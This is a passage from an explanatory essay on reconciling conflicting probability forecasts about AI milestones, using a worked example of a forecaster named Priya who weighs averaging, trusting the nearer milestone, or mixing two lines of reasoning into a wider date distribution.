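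Reconciling a person's forecasts can also destroy useful evidence. The size of the original conflict shows how settled the person's view was, and the experiments with students suggest that coherence is most informative when people have had little chance to make their answers match.

An interviewer can reduce these problems by recording the original answers before mentioning the conflict, then asking for the reasons behind each forecast before asking for new numbers. The person should be free to change one answer, both or neither, or to reject the link between the milestones. With these precautions, asking about the conflict seems worthwhile, because the person may find a mistake and the interviewer still has the original forecasts.

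### Averaging, trusting the nearer milestone or widening the spread

If Priya finds a plain mistake, she only needs to correct it. Otherwise, she can choose new numbers in several ways.

Averaging makes sense if Priya has no reason to trust one answer more than the other, and the theorem guarantees that the result will score better than her original answers. But moving both forecasts to 40% implies there is no chance that, by the end of 2036, AI will be able to wire a house but not do every other job, which Priya is unlikely to believe. She could instead choose 45% for house wiring and 35% for every job, leaving a 10% chance that AI can do only the wiring. This pair also scores better than her original answers in every case, with scores of 0.325, 0.425 and 0.725.

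Priya could trust the nearer milestone, keep her 30% for house wiring and lower the end state to, say, 15%. Nearer milestones are usually easier to picture, and events will test them sooner. She also knows more about robots than about most other jobs. An economist who has studied automation for years but spent ten seconds on house wiring should probably keep the end-state forecast and raise the one for wiring. Near forecasts can also be badly wrong. LEAP's experts expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a time horizon that it may well have reached already. Anyone who had moved their end date later to fit that forecast would have spread the error to the rest of their timeline.

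If Priya finds both arguments convincing, she can keep both and widen the spread of her dates. Suppose her reasoning from AI research gives a 50% chance of AI doing every job by the end of 2036, and her reasoning from robotics gives 15%. She works out a full set of dates from each line of reasoning and averages the probabilities.

| Chance that AI can do every job by the end of | From AI research | From robotics | Equal mix |
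|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 2036 | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| 2042 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 2060 | 95% | 75% | 85% |

The quartiles are 10 years apart in the forecast from AI research and 18 years apart in the one from robotics. In the mix they are about 21 years apart, from roughly 2034 to 2055. Priya also needs a forecast for house wiring from each line of reasoning. If robotics gives 30% by the end of 2036 and AI research gives 60%, the mix gives 45%. Each line of reasoning is consistent by itself, so the mix is too.

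Priya doesn't know which line of reasoning is right, and the wider spread reflects that uncertainty better than a single compromise date. But if one of her answers was a mistake, mixing them is a poor choice because half of the mistake would remain. The mix also hides the disagreement that produced it, so she should publish both sets of dates beside it. If robots are wiring houses by 2030, readers can then see that her reasoning from robotics was too pessimistic and give it less weight.
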